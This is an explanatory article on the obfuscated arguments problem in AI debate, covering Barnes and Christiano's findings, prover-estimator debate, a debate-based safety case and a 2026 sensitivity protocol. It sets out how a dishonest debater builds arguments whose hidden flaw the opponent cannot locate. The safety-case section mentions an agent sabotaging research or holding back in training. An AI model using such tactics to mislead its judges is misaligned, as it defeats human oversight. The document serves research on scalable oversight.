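# The Obfuscated Arguments Problem in AI Debate

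## How AI debate works and how a hidden flaw defeats it

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two AI systems argue before a judge, either a person or a model standing in for one. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalises the loser. If the method works, each debater finds the weak point in the other's case, which is the hard part, and the judge only has to check that point.

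The main theoretical obstacle to debate is the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can sometimes support a false conclusion with a long argument that both sides know contains an error, though neither can find it. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, described the problem in December 2020, and much of the theoretical work on debate since then has focused on overcoming it.

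### The 2018 proposal

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), illustrates the need for debate with the example of an AI that writes a legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would take a very long time to check the contract. A second AI, trained to find flaws, could point to a few bad lines, which a lawyer could judge quickly. But the second AI may be wrong or lying, so the first needs a chance to reply, and the second needs a chance to answer that reply.

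*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned this exchange into a game. Two agents see the same question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins while the other loses.

The debate stays short because it follows only one line of dispute. Irving and colleagues compare it with Go. A novice can't judge a champion's move directly, because its quality depends on every possible continuation, but can count the score at the end of a game in which a second champion did their best to punish the move. When strong opponents choose the path, that single path is evidence about the whole tree of possible paths.

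Theoretical versions of debate rely on decomposition. One debater, conventionally called Alice, splits her claim into subclaims whose answers together settle it. Her opponent, Bob, disputes one of them, Alice splits that one in turn, and they continue until the judge can check what remains. *Writeup*, an early-2020 account of debate experiments at OpenAI by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, gives a small example with prime numbers. Alice claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8. She has to say how many lie in each half, and her numbers have to add up, so she claims 5 up to 10 and 4 above it. The 4 is right, so Bob disputes the 5. Alice then claims 3 primes up to 5 and 2 from 6 to 10, and Bob disputes the 2. The judge checks the five numbers from 6 to 10, sees that only 7 is prime, and Alice loses.

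The same game works on ranges too large for a judge to check alone. There are about a trillion numbers below 2^40, and forty halvings reduce a dispute about how many of them are prime to a dispute about a single number. Because Alice's total is false, her count for at least one of the two halves must also be false at each step, and Bob can find that half because he can count the primes in each.

Irving and colleagues stated the general version as a theorem. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick (polynomial-time) computations can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. The same judge checking a single expert's written work can answer only questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. Theorists believe NP is much smaller than PSPACE.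 The theorem implied that a judge of limited ability could supervise agents far more intelligent than the judge.

The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this, calling the result an analogy and resting the practical case on a separate claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They considered whether this holds in a given setting an empirical question. Their one experiment gave the claim some support. They hid a handwritten digit from a weak image classifier, which acted as judge, and had two agents take turns revealing a total of six pixels, with one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% with pixels chosen by the debaters. But the honest agent could see the whole digit and search thousands of continuations before each move, so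 the experiment did not test what happens when refuting a lie takes more work than the honest agent can do.

### When Bob can no longer count

Barnes and colleagues describe a version of the primes example in which Bob is weaker. Both debaters can count exactly only within small ranges and have to estimate beyond that, though they happen to know the true total for one big range. If Alice adds 8 to that total, she can split the range and raise her estimate for each half by 4, so that the two add up to her false figure. Each half now looks slightly high, but Bob has only estimates of his own and cannot tell which to attack. The excess in each part falls to about 2 at the next split, and then to 1. After twenty halvings there are roughly a million small ranges, and around eight of them contain a miscount. If Bob picks a half at random at every split, his chance of reaching one of those eight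 is about 1 in 130,000.

Bob knows the true total, so he knows that Alice is lying, but he cannot identify the specific error. An obfuscated argument is a decomposition of this kind. It supports a false claim and contains an error that neither debater can feasibly locate, though both know it is there.

DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the simplest case, in which one subclaim is false and neither debater knows which. The opponent "can do no better than random guessing", so it has nothing to show the judge. In April 2025 the company called how to change debate to avoid this problem "an area of active research" and listed it among its priorities for theoretical work. A month later, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe, listed obfuscated arguments as the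 main way debate could reach the wrong result. Later protocols, beginning with *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), reduce the problem.

The OpenAI group had already fixed several other flaws in debate. The neatest fix was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved copy of its opponent. The copy has not seen the later moves, so it cannot reinterpret its earlier words to suit them. Cross-examination catches a dishonest debater that changes its story, but it does not stop obfuscated arguments, because a debater can make them without changing its story.

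### Factoring

A clear example comes from arithmetic. One can show that a number is composite, meaning that it has smaller factors, without finding any of them. For every odd prime p, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13.

*Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's December 2020 post on the problem, applies this to RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. The honest debater runs a reliable test, proves that the test is reliable, and concludes that RSA-2048 has prime factors. The dishonest debater says that it has none, picks some number X, and splits the claim into two subclaims, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above X. At least one of these is false, but an opponent who could always tell which could factor the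 number by asking about narrower and narrower intervals. So the honest debater has to guess, and after enough splits the dispute concerns an interval that almost certainly contains no factor. The dishonest debater can also claim that some step in the honest proof must be wrong without saying which.

Barnes and Christiano offer this only as an illustration and do not expect it to cause problems in a real debate, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in the primality proof would be much easier to find than a factor. A capable opponent's failure to find a mistake would then be evidence for the proof, whereas failing to find a factor of an enormous number is almost no evidence that none exists. A judge could learn to discount arguments that rely on the second kind of failure.

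An argument is obfuscated only relative to what the debaters can work out, so the example also depends on who is debating. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) reports factoring a 270-digit challenge number with Anthropic's model Claude on 19 September 2026. The trick no longer works for that number, since Bob can look up the factors and go straight to an interval that holds one. It still works for RSA-2048, which the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* listed as unbroken on 1 December 2026 and estimated to be some 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896, the public record.

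### A tree with one false leaf

In the appendix to their post, Barnes and Christiano build an obfuscated argument using only formal logic. Alice wants to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, is as likely to be true as false, and claims both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, "A implies F" is false because F is false. If A is false, "A implies F" is true, because in formal logic an implication with a false condition counts as true.

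She then splits each claim with a fresh coin-flip statement, B for the first and C for the second. That gives four leaves:

- 1.1: B ⇒ A
- 1.2: (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- 2.1: C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- 2.2: (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

| The facts | The only false leaf |
|---|---|
| A false, B true | 1.1 |
| A false, B false | 1.2 |
| A true, C true | 2.1 |
| A true, C false | 2.2 |

In the top row, B is true and A is false, so leaf 1.1 is false. Leaf 1.2 has that false statement as its condition, so it is true. Leaves 2.1 and 2.2 are both implications that end in "A implies F". That ending is true because A is false, and an implication with a true ending is always true. The other rows work the same way. All four rows are equally likely, so each leaf has a one in four chance of being the false one.

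The leaves have this odd shape so that a split never adds or removes an error. If Alice splits a statement S into "X implies S" and "(X implies S) implies S", then whatever X is, both parts are true if S is true, and exactly one is false if S is false. When the original statement is false, each new level doubles the number of leaves but still only one is false, so at depth 10 the false leaf is one of 1,024.

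Alice does not have to write out all 1,024 leaves, only the ten splits along the path that Bob chooses. Bob could reach the false leaf if he knew whether A was true, then whether B or C was, and so on down, but Alice picked those statements because he does not know. At the bottom, she says that the leaf is certainly true. Bob can honestly say only that it is true with a probability of 99.9%. If he guessed at every split, Alice is right about the leaf 1,023 times out of 1,024.

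### The physics debates of 2020

Barnes and Christiano found this problem by watching people debate questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The debaters were people who knew physics well, among them researchers and paid contractors, and one of the two had to defend a wrong answer. Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan in April 2021 that the judges were online workers who knew little physics. To qualify, judges eventually had to answer all five questions of a reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. In early 2020 the group wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes for each debate.

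An early sign of the problem appeared when Barnes argued both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that, ignoring friction, the two jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest debater could use Bernoulli's principle, that faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure, to make a seemingly plausible case that one jet went farther. Barnes and colleagues report that, as the honest debater, she was pretty sure this case was wrong but could not say where the error was.

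By December the group had a general recipe. The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must be strong enough to support the answer once the judge accepts it, and it must sound like something an honest debater would bring up. The debater argues for the subclaim, argues that it implies the answer, and repeats the procedure many times. By the end, the dishonest debater is either defending something true or has many false premises from which a false conclusion follows easily. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics question they were studying. They published trees for three of them: the iceberg, a train on a circular track, and a ball on a string.

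It would be hard to teach judges to distrust arguments like these, because honest arguments look much the same. Barnes and Christiano compared two honest trees, each of which had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree open. An error at any one of many nodes could have invalidated the conclusion. The two sides barely disagreed at the leaves, where the widest gap was about 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident about a point of physics, a requirement Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable. The liar's argument also differs from the way anyone would come to the belief, but this doesn't help judges much, because an expert who saw the answer by intuition also has to construct a different, longer argument for a layperson.

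Theorists call a debate protocol sound if Bob can beat a debater who defends a false claim, and complete if an honest debater who defends a true claim can win. A judge who trusts any long argument that survives a few checks gives up soundness, but distrusting all of them gives up completeness, because honest experts need long arguments too.

The group demonstrated the problem with examples and did not report how often obfuscated arguments fooled judges. Barnes told Filan that the group had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can do this; they had come up with a number of such arguments and looked them over. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reader was told that nobody had done so systematically. Barnes also told Filan that an argument of this kind about mechanics might strike her as fishy, but that in quantum physics she would have no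 idea what a reasonable argument looked like.

### What limited debaters can establish

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters can do only a feasible amount of computing, debate can establish only what a debater could have written out in full for someone to check. In complexity terms, the class of problems debate can solve shrinks from PSPACE to MA (Merlin–Arthur). These are problems for which a powerful prover, Merlin, can supply a proof of manageable length that a limited checker, Arthur, verifies with the help of coin tosses. MA is NP with some randomness added, so debate does roughly no better than a single expert presenting a proof to a judge. Barnes and Christiano point out that, with enough resources to check every step, both debaters could write down their whole proofs and have a model trained to imitate a human checker read them. They make an exception for arguments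 that fail only if many steps are wrong, since random checks would soon find one of the errors.

The practical loss could be large. Experts often have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer, but they are far less often able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could verify step by step.

Iterated amplification, an earlier proposal of Christiano's, has the same problem, even though it involves no opponent. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, a model answers those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly, and repeat the process with harder questions. The counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model cannot reliably answer. In the discussion under the post, Barnes and Christiano say that a tree of questions that contains some of these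 and leads to a wrong answer can look just like a good tree until someone expands all of it.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied in January 2021 that he was not too discouraged. He argued that the physics problems are deliberately counterintuitive and sometimes confuse people with doctorates in the subject, so baffling transcripts about them are weak evidence about fields that both debaters know thoroughly. The debaters also could not settle a point by testing a prediction. Ngo thought Barnes and Christiano were asking too much in wanting debate to extract everything a model knows. He argued that reliable access to part of that knowledge would already be useful, and that noticing a coming catastrophe should be easier than settling every subtle question. His point about the physics problems is fair, given how informal the evidence was. But it does not apply to the logic tree, which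 works in any subject that has enough statements the debaters cannot settle. In 2021 nobody had measured how many subjects do.

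## Prover-estimator debate and its price

An obfuscated argument works because Alice expands only one path through her argument, so nobody reads the step that is wrong. The first theoretical response, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), requires Alice to write out every step. Bob then points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

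If the full argument takes T steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, which is not much more than solving the problem takes. The number of human judgements stays constant regardless of the argument's length. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because each step is small enough for a person to judge and Bob can go through them all.

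Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One step might exclude a study for a flawed method, and people may disagree about whether it is flawed. So Alice states a probability, say 3/4, that a human rater would see the flaw. If Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if about three-quarters of them see it. For judgements of this sort, Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to assume that small errors in single answers do not change the conclusion. This holds if the conclusion depends on the average of many yes-or-no answers, but not if it depends on whether the number of yeses is odd, since one wrong answer would flip it.

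The drawback is that the guarantee covers only arguments that a person could have read and checked in full, given enough time, and these can be very long. A model may instead rely on shortcuts learned in training, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post on this work, suggests that the human-readable equivalent of a shortcut could be as long as the training data. Splitting each claim into q subclaims, d levels deep, produces q^d claims at the bottom level, or a million when q is 10 and d is 6. The time needed grows at the same rate, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls infeasible in most cases.

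Recursion would shorten the work, but it brings back the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that an AI can judge, and each unpacks into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. The argument written out in full has a million steps. If Alice unpacks only the step Bob disputes, she writes 2,000. But the upper 1,000 may now include claims that neither debater can check, so Bob again has to guess which step is flawed.

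*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores one possible solution, letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument depends on. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice which ranges contain a factor. Since he knows the answer, he can catch her bluffing. For some problems, though, nobody can efficiently produce a realistic question together with its answer. A reader also pointed out that the fresh copy could just say "I don't know". The reader was told in reply that nobody knew how to make the idea work and that a different protocol would follow.

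### How the protocol works

That protocol was prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and Irving summarised in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (June 2025). It keeps the recursion, but Bob now estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to find the error. The steps below follow the July 2026 revision of the underlying paper.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small starting reward, which on average is proportional to the probability Bob gives her answer.
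2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. These imply a probability for the main claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she wins the difference on average. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
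5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with Bob's probability for that subclaim as the new target.
6. At the bottom, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and Alice wins or loses the difference between the verdict and Bob's figure.

The debate is a zero-sum game between Alice and Bob. A copy of Alice that has not seen the debate provides the evidence for the last claim, so Alice cannot tailor it to the dispute. Each round counts ρ times as much as the one before, where ρ is the sensitivity the protocol is set for. An argument has sensitivity ρ if errors of at most ε in the subclaims' probabilities can shift the main claim's probability by at most ρ times ε.

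Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which have to be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. In ordinary debate, Bob would have to guess. In prover-estimator debate, he says that the main claim is false, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each has a 90% chance of being true. These statements are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check. The subclaim she picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is 0.1 too low. If she splits that subclaim into ten in the same way, each new part has a 1 in 100 chance of containing the error. Bob therefore gives each part a 99% chance of being true, which is only 0.01 too low if the part is true.

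Alice also gains nothing on average by calling every figure too low. When the figure is 90%, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time. This averages zero, and the growing weights don't change that. To do better, she would need to know where the error is. Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this to reviewing a program written as one giant function. The program is probably full of bugs, but its author may not know where they are either.

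Alice does better when she is honest. Suppose her claim is true, Bob gives it only 60%, and her argument has a sensitivity of 2. Bob's estimate is 0.4 too low, so to stay consistent he has to be at least 0.2 too low on some subclaim at the first split, 0.1 at the second and 0.05 at the third. Alice follows the largest error each time. After the third split, the judge confirms the last claim and Bob loses 0.05. His low opening estimate had saved him only 0.025, which is 0.4 of a starting reward of 1/16, so he loses twice what he gained by lying. If he switches to the truth partway down, he loses the same 0.05 in the consistency check.

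### What the theorem guarantees

The paper's main result, Theorem 6.1, has two parts. Here, V is Alice's total reward, d is the number of levels of splitting, and q is the number of subclaims in each split.

The completeness half assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim in the decomposition correctly, and that her argument has sensitivity at most ρ wherever the debate might go. She can then secure, against a Bob of any size,

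E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

If each assumption fails on at most a fraction γ of questions, this holds for at least 1 − 2γ of them.

The soundness half makes neither assumption. Whatever strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob of limited size who holds her average reward over all questions to

E[V] ≤ P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η

Here η is a margin that shrinks as Bob gets more computing power. If Alice is right 80% of the time, she earns at most about 80% of the honest reward, so she does best by answering correctly. Developers could also look at her average reward to see whether training worked.

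Together, the two halves leave a usable gap between honest and dishonest play. With ten subclaims and five levels, a Bob who attacks subclaims at random finds a single hidden error about once in 100,000 debates, far too rarely to be a useful training signal. For arguments with a sensitivity of 2, prover-estimator debate needs on the order of 2^5, or 32, debates.

Bob pays for this. The theorem bounds his size by

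O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²)

where n is the length of the question and Bob may consult Alice's own strategy at every step of his computation. Each extra subclaim per split multiplies the bound by about eight, and with ten subclaims the factor 2^(3q) alone is about a billion. The exponential comes from the number of combinations of true and false subclaims, 2^q, to each of which Bob has to assign a probability. Ten separate figures would not be enough. If the ten 90% subclaims in the example were independent, there would be a 35% chance that all of them held, yet Bob knows the chance is zero. The margin η also has to be smaller than the honest reward, so Bob's cost climbs with sensitivity and depth too. The result therefore suits arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

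The soundness guarantee is an average over questions. Bob's 90% estimate is right in that, over many such arguments, nine in ten of the subclaims Alice picks are true. In any one debate the subclaim is either true or false, and a lying Alice may get lucky. An average guarantee is enough for training, which responds to average reward, but it doesn't protect someone who relies on the verdict of a single debate. The October 2026 protocol offers a guarantee for each question.

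The proof also shows that a good Bob exists without giving a practical way to compute him. The procedure starts with equal probabilities for every combination. It then looks for a test, built from Alice's strategy, that can tell Bob's probabilities from the truth, and adjusts them to defeat that test. After a limited number of adjustments no test succeeds, so the finished Bob is fairly small. But each adjustment compares his probabilities with the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to find, so the procedure "cannot be run", as the paper puts it. Ordinary training would have to find such a Bob another way, and the theorem does not show that it will.

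### True claims without a stable argument

An honest Alice can still lose if her argument is a chain. Suppose that ten subclaims are all true and the main claim needs every one of them. Bob can say, just as he did about the obfuscated argument, that the main claim is false and that exactly one of the ten subclaims is wrong, giving each a 90% chance of being true. He is badly wrong about the main claim but off by only 0.1 on any subclaim. With rewards set for a sensitivity of 2 and a single split, he saves 0.25 by denying the main claim and loses 0.1 when the judge confirms the subclaim, so he does better by lying and the protocol rejects a true claim.

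The chain's sensitivity is 10. Developers could set the rewards to allow for that, but the honest reward would then shrink tenfold with each level, and the protocol would lose its advantage over writing everything out. The protocol works well only for stable arguments, those with low sensitivity at every step. For instance, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a sixth of all the studies could prove worthless without giving the other side a majority. An unstable argument prevents Alice from establishing a true answer, but it doesn't help her pass off a false one, because soundness does not depend on stability.

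The 2025 preprint required a stronger condition, under which errors shrink from the subclaims to the main claim. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, if Bob believes each subclaim with 90% probability, he should believe the main claim with, for example, 95%. This is impossible if Bob can choose how his doubts about the subclaims are correlated, because he can put 90% on all of them being true and 10% on all of them being false, which gives the main claim 90% as well. The preprint's main theorem contained an error, and the July 2026 revision replaces it with the version above, in which errors may grow by a factor of ρ at each step and the honest reward falls accordingly.

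The revision also drops the 2025 preprint's general result that a stable version of an argument exists whenever its basic claims have enough independent evidence behind them. The preprint's construction copied John von Neumann's method for making reliable circuits out of unreliable parts, which repeats each component and takes a majority vote. Majority voting reduces errors when they are independent, but Bob can correlate his errors. The revised appendices contain no proof of this result, and the revision leaves open which problems have stable decompositions. The drug example still holds because its sensitivity is low even when Bob correlates his errors.

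### Barnes's objection

In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She found the reference to avoiding obfuscation in the paper's title a bit misleading. Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute asked why, given that the protocol confined the problem to completeness. Barnes answered that she had always thought of it as a completeness problem. She and Christiano had wanted a way to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and in her view the new protocol did not solve their original examples.

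The example of the ten-subclaim chain supports her. Bob gives the same answer whether all ten subclaims are true or one is false, and he wins under the protocol in both cases. The theorem still improves on recursive debate, in which the liar could win, but it leaves an honest expert with a long, fragile argument no better off.

One of Barnes's two hopes was that the problem seldom comes up in practice. Obfuscated arguments may be hard to build for most claims, and she thought her own 2020 method might fail under fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know. Or there may usually be an honest argument that is short and stable. She acknowledged that the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

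As a counterexample, Barnes cited Christiano's case of unsupervised translation. A model that has read a lot of text in a language, without any translations, may come to know what a sentence means. Its reason is roughly that it has seen many related sentences, and that is hard to turn into a short argument for a judge who doesn't know the language. Barnes thought such cases might be rare. A commenter under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* raised the same example and suspected that a false translation would soon contradict itself. If so, a dishonest debater would struggle too, but the honest one would still need an argument the judge could follow.

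She also hopes for a protocol that recognises when the debaters' understanding matches the structure of the debate, so that they could quickly find the faulty branch if there were one. She thinks this separates the honest argument in the factoring example, whose lemmas the debaters can quickly check, from the obfuscated one. With such a protocol, a judge could trust some long and fragile honest arguments.

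Irving agreed with her assessment. He said his group at the UK AI Security Institute hoped to run more debates with human participants and build datasets to test for obfuscated arguments, since experiments after 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Pfau suggested asking debaters whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a correct but unusual proof, so the honest one would have to argue from a sense of what is natural. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like in that case.

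Another reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that the theory assumes both have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. He thought that if Bob could also see Alice's thoughts or context, she shouldn't be able to hide things from him. If Alice is stronger or very different, he said, "we should expect arguments which A can navigate in ways B can't defend against", and any result of this kind needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows". In the theorem, Bob gets that knowledge by consulting Alice's strategy as he computes, so the theorem's assumptions don't hold when a developer pits a strong prover against a weaker estimator.

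### The 2025 safety case

The UK AI Security Institute built on the protocol before the preprint appeared. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from May 2025, describes a hypothetical AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research and wants to show that the agent will not sabotage that research. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about twelve hours at a time, does work that would take people a week or two, and sends back something like a research paper. The company trains the agent by debate before and during deployment, and the safety case allows a small rate of errors.

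One of the sketch's four main claims is that an agent that plays the debate game well gives mostly correct answers. It supports this by comparing debate with an ideal process that expands every argument and counterargument and has a judge consider each branch. Debate has to reach nearly the same answers with feasible resources. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, then unpublished, to keep obfuscated arguments from preventing this, and calls for a proof that the protocol comes close enough to the ideal process. It also needs a proof that two efficient debaters exist who play the game close to optimally.

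The corrected theorem supplies part of this. The sketch left the evidence for stability blank because nobody yet knew how to show that small errors would not change the outcome. It treats this gap mainly as a loss of usefulness, since the protocol would return no answer to an unstable question. The sketch also notes that the protocol lacks cross-examination, so a debater might define a term differently in different subclaims without the judge noticing. Other claims in the case depend on reliable human judgements and on evidence that the agent is not holding back during training, and the sketch concludes that the whole argument "is not strong with current techniques".

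The protocol may be poorly suited to AI research. According to the sketch, research taste and plans can be hard to defend step by step, because some of the knowledge behind them comes from having seen many examples. If most of the agent's useful judgements are hard to defend this way, the company would get few answers from it.

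## The October 2026 protocol and the limit it proves

Prover-estimator debate requires Bob to assign good probabilities to Alice's subclaims, but its proof does not show how to train him to do this. In October 2026, Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In this protocol, Bob works out from the structure of Alice's argument how much her conclusion depends on each subclaim, then picks one at random to pursue, without estimating any probabilities. The four researchers also proved that no protocol can do much better if its only information about the disputed claims comes from asking for human judgments.

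### Rules of the debate

Before the debate starts, everyone agrees on a rule for combining subclaims (such as a majority vote), a sensitivity limit ρ, and a number of levels d.

1. Alice answers the main question.
2. She splits her claim into q subclaims and says whether each is true or false. If her answers don't produce her main claim under the agreed rule, she loses at once.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the result is above ρ, Alice loses at once.
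4. Otherwise Bob draws one subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. Alice has to defend her answer to it, starting again from step 2.
5. After d splits, the judge answers the question that remains. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

In Li and colleagues' example, Alice, an AI agent that does social science research, claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the published literature supports it. Each subclaim is that a particular paper is correct and supports the assumption, and a majority vote over the subclaims decides the main claim. True answers to the subclaims must always produce the true answer to the main claim, and a person must be able to confirm this easily. Otherwise Alice could list only papers that support the assumption.

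### Measuring sensitivity

Bob measures sensitivity with a quantity from theoretical computer science called fractional block sensitivity. It is high when errors could change the conclusion even though each individual subclaim is very likely to be right.

A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them, and to no others, would change the conclusion. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of at least zero, so that the blocks containing any one subclaim weigh no more than 1 in total. Fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that this allows:

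max Σ_B w_B, subject to Σ_(B containing i) w_B ≤ 1 for every subclaim i

This is a linear program, and every linear program has a twin with the same solution value. Here the twin puts a weight t_i of at least zero on each subclaim:

min Σ_i t_i, subject to Σ_(i in B) t_i ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B

Bob uses the second version. He divides his attention according to the weights, so that every set of errors that could matter gets at least one unit of it. He divides each weight by the total to get his probabilities.

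Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her. She loses her majority only if at least 17 of those 66 are wrong, which would leave her with 49. Bob therefore puts a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 and none on the other 33. The weights add up to 66/17, so the sensitivity is about 4. If only 50 papers support her, a single error is enough, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 50. A chain of q steps that must all hold has a sensitivity of q.

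| Alice's argument at each level | Errors needed to overturn it | Sensitivity ρ | ρ³ (three levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99, with 66 in favour | 17 | about 4 | 64 |
| Majority of 99, with 50 in favour | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| Chain of 99 steps | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

A slightly larger majority greatly reduces the sensitivity, to about 9 with 55 papers in favour. The sensitivity depends on Alice's answers as well as the rule. If she says that a chain fails and names the one false step, only her answer about that step can change the conclusion, so the sensitivity is 1 and Bob goes straight to that step. Refuting a chain therefore takes little work for anyone who knows where the flaw is, but establishing one takes a lot.

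### Why Bob catches false claims

Suppose Alice's main claim is false. Her answers to the subclaims imply it, so at least one of them is wrong. Correcting all the wrong answers would change the conclusion, which means that together they form a sensitive block. Bob does not know which block it is, but his weights give every sensitive block at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ. He therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has a false claim to defend at the next level, where the same reasoning applies. After d levels, the judge faces a false answer with probability at least

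ρ^(−d)

With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, the chance of catching a false claim in a single run is at least 1 in 64, so over about 300 runs a false claim is caught 99% of the time. An honest Alice wins every run if she can answer every subclaim and keep each split within the limit.

The protocol is useful against obfuscated arguments only when the tree is shallow as well as low in sensitivity. Li and colleagues assume a depth that grows with the logarithm of the question's length. In the factoring example from 2020, each split has two parts, so the sensitivity is only 2. But the smaller factor of RSA-2048 could be almost anywhere below 2^1024. Narrowing that range to single numbers takes about 1,024 halvings, so the guaranteed chance of catching the lie is only 1 in 2^1024.

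### Gains over prover-estimator debate

The new guarantee holds for each question, not only on average. This October result shows that an average-case analysis is not necessary, contrary to the belief expressed in the July 2026 revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which all four researchers had co-written.

Honesty is also now a dominant strategy, the best policy for each debater whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, a good strategy for Bob depends on Alice's, so the July revision recommended training him several times for every update to Alice. In the new protocol, Bob follows the same procedure against every opponent. The proof puts no limit on Alice's abilities, so it also covers the case that worried Irving, in which Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. She can choose how to split her claims, but she cannot lower Bob's chance of finding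 an error below the bound.

Bob's job is also much easier. For a vote among 99 papers, the bound on Bob's size in the older protocol includes a factor of 2^297. In the new protocol, Bob only has to pick one of the 66 favourable papers at random, which a short program could do. An irregular rule would make his job harder because the linear program can have nearly 2^q constraints, so the job stays easy only if the rule is simple or the splits are small.

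The new protocol handles the same class of problems as the older one. An argument is stable in the older protocol's sense exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ. When Bob spreads his doubts over several subclaims, he is in effect putting weights on blocks, and the most damage he can do is given by the linear program that defines fractional block sensitivity. Both protocols therefore reject a true claim if Alice's only argument for it is a long chain.

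Both also rely on the judge being right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct. If the judge instead got one final question in a hundred wrong, an honest Alice would lose about three times over 300 runs with a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, so one loss would no longer show that Alice was dishonest. A dishonest Alice might lose only seven or eight times.

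During training, debaters also have to learn how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that training can fail to find a winning strategy even when one exists. It constructs cases in which opposing debaters never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. In other cases, a learner that would make m mistakes with a perfect judge makes on the order of m × k when the judge gives k wrong verdicts. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, the learner sees the labels directly, and its error rate can settle at the rate of wrong labels. The paper's constructions are worst cases and do not show how often these failures would occur in real training.

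### The lower bound

Li and colleagues prove that running a debate on the order of ρ^d times is unavoidable if human judgment is a black box, which a protocol can query but not look inside. This holds even if Bob and the judge are treated as one checker that sees Alice's whole tree of subclaims, can talk to her freely, and can choose each question in light of earlier answers.

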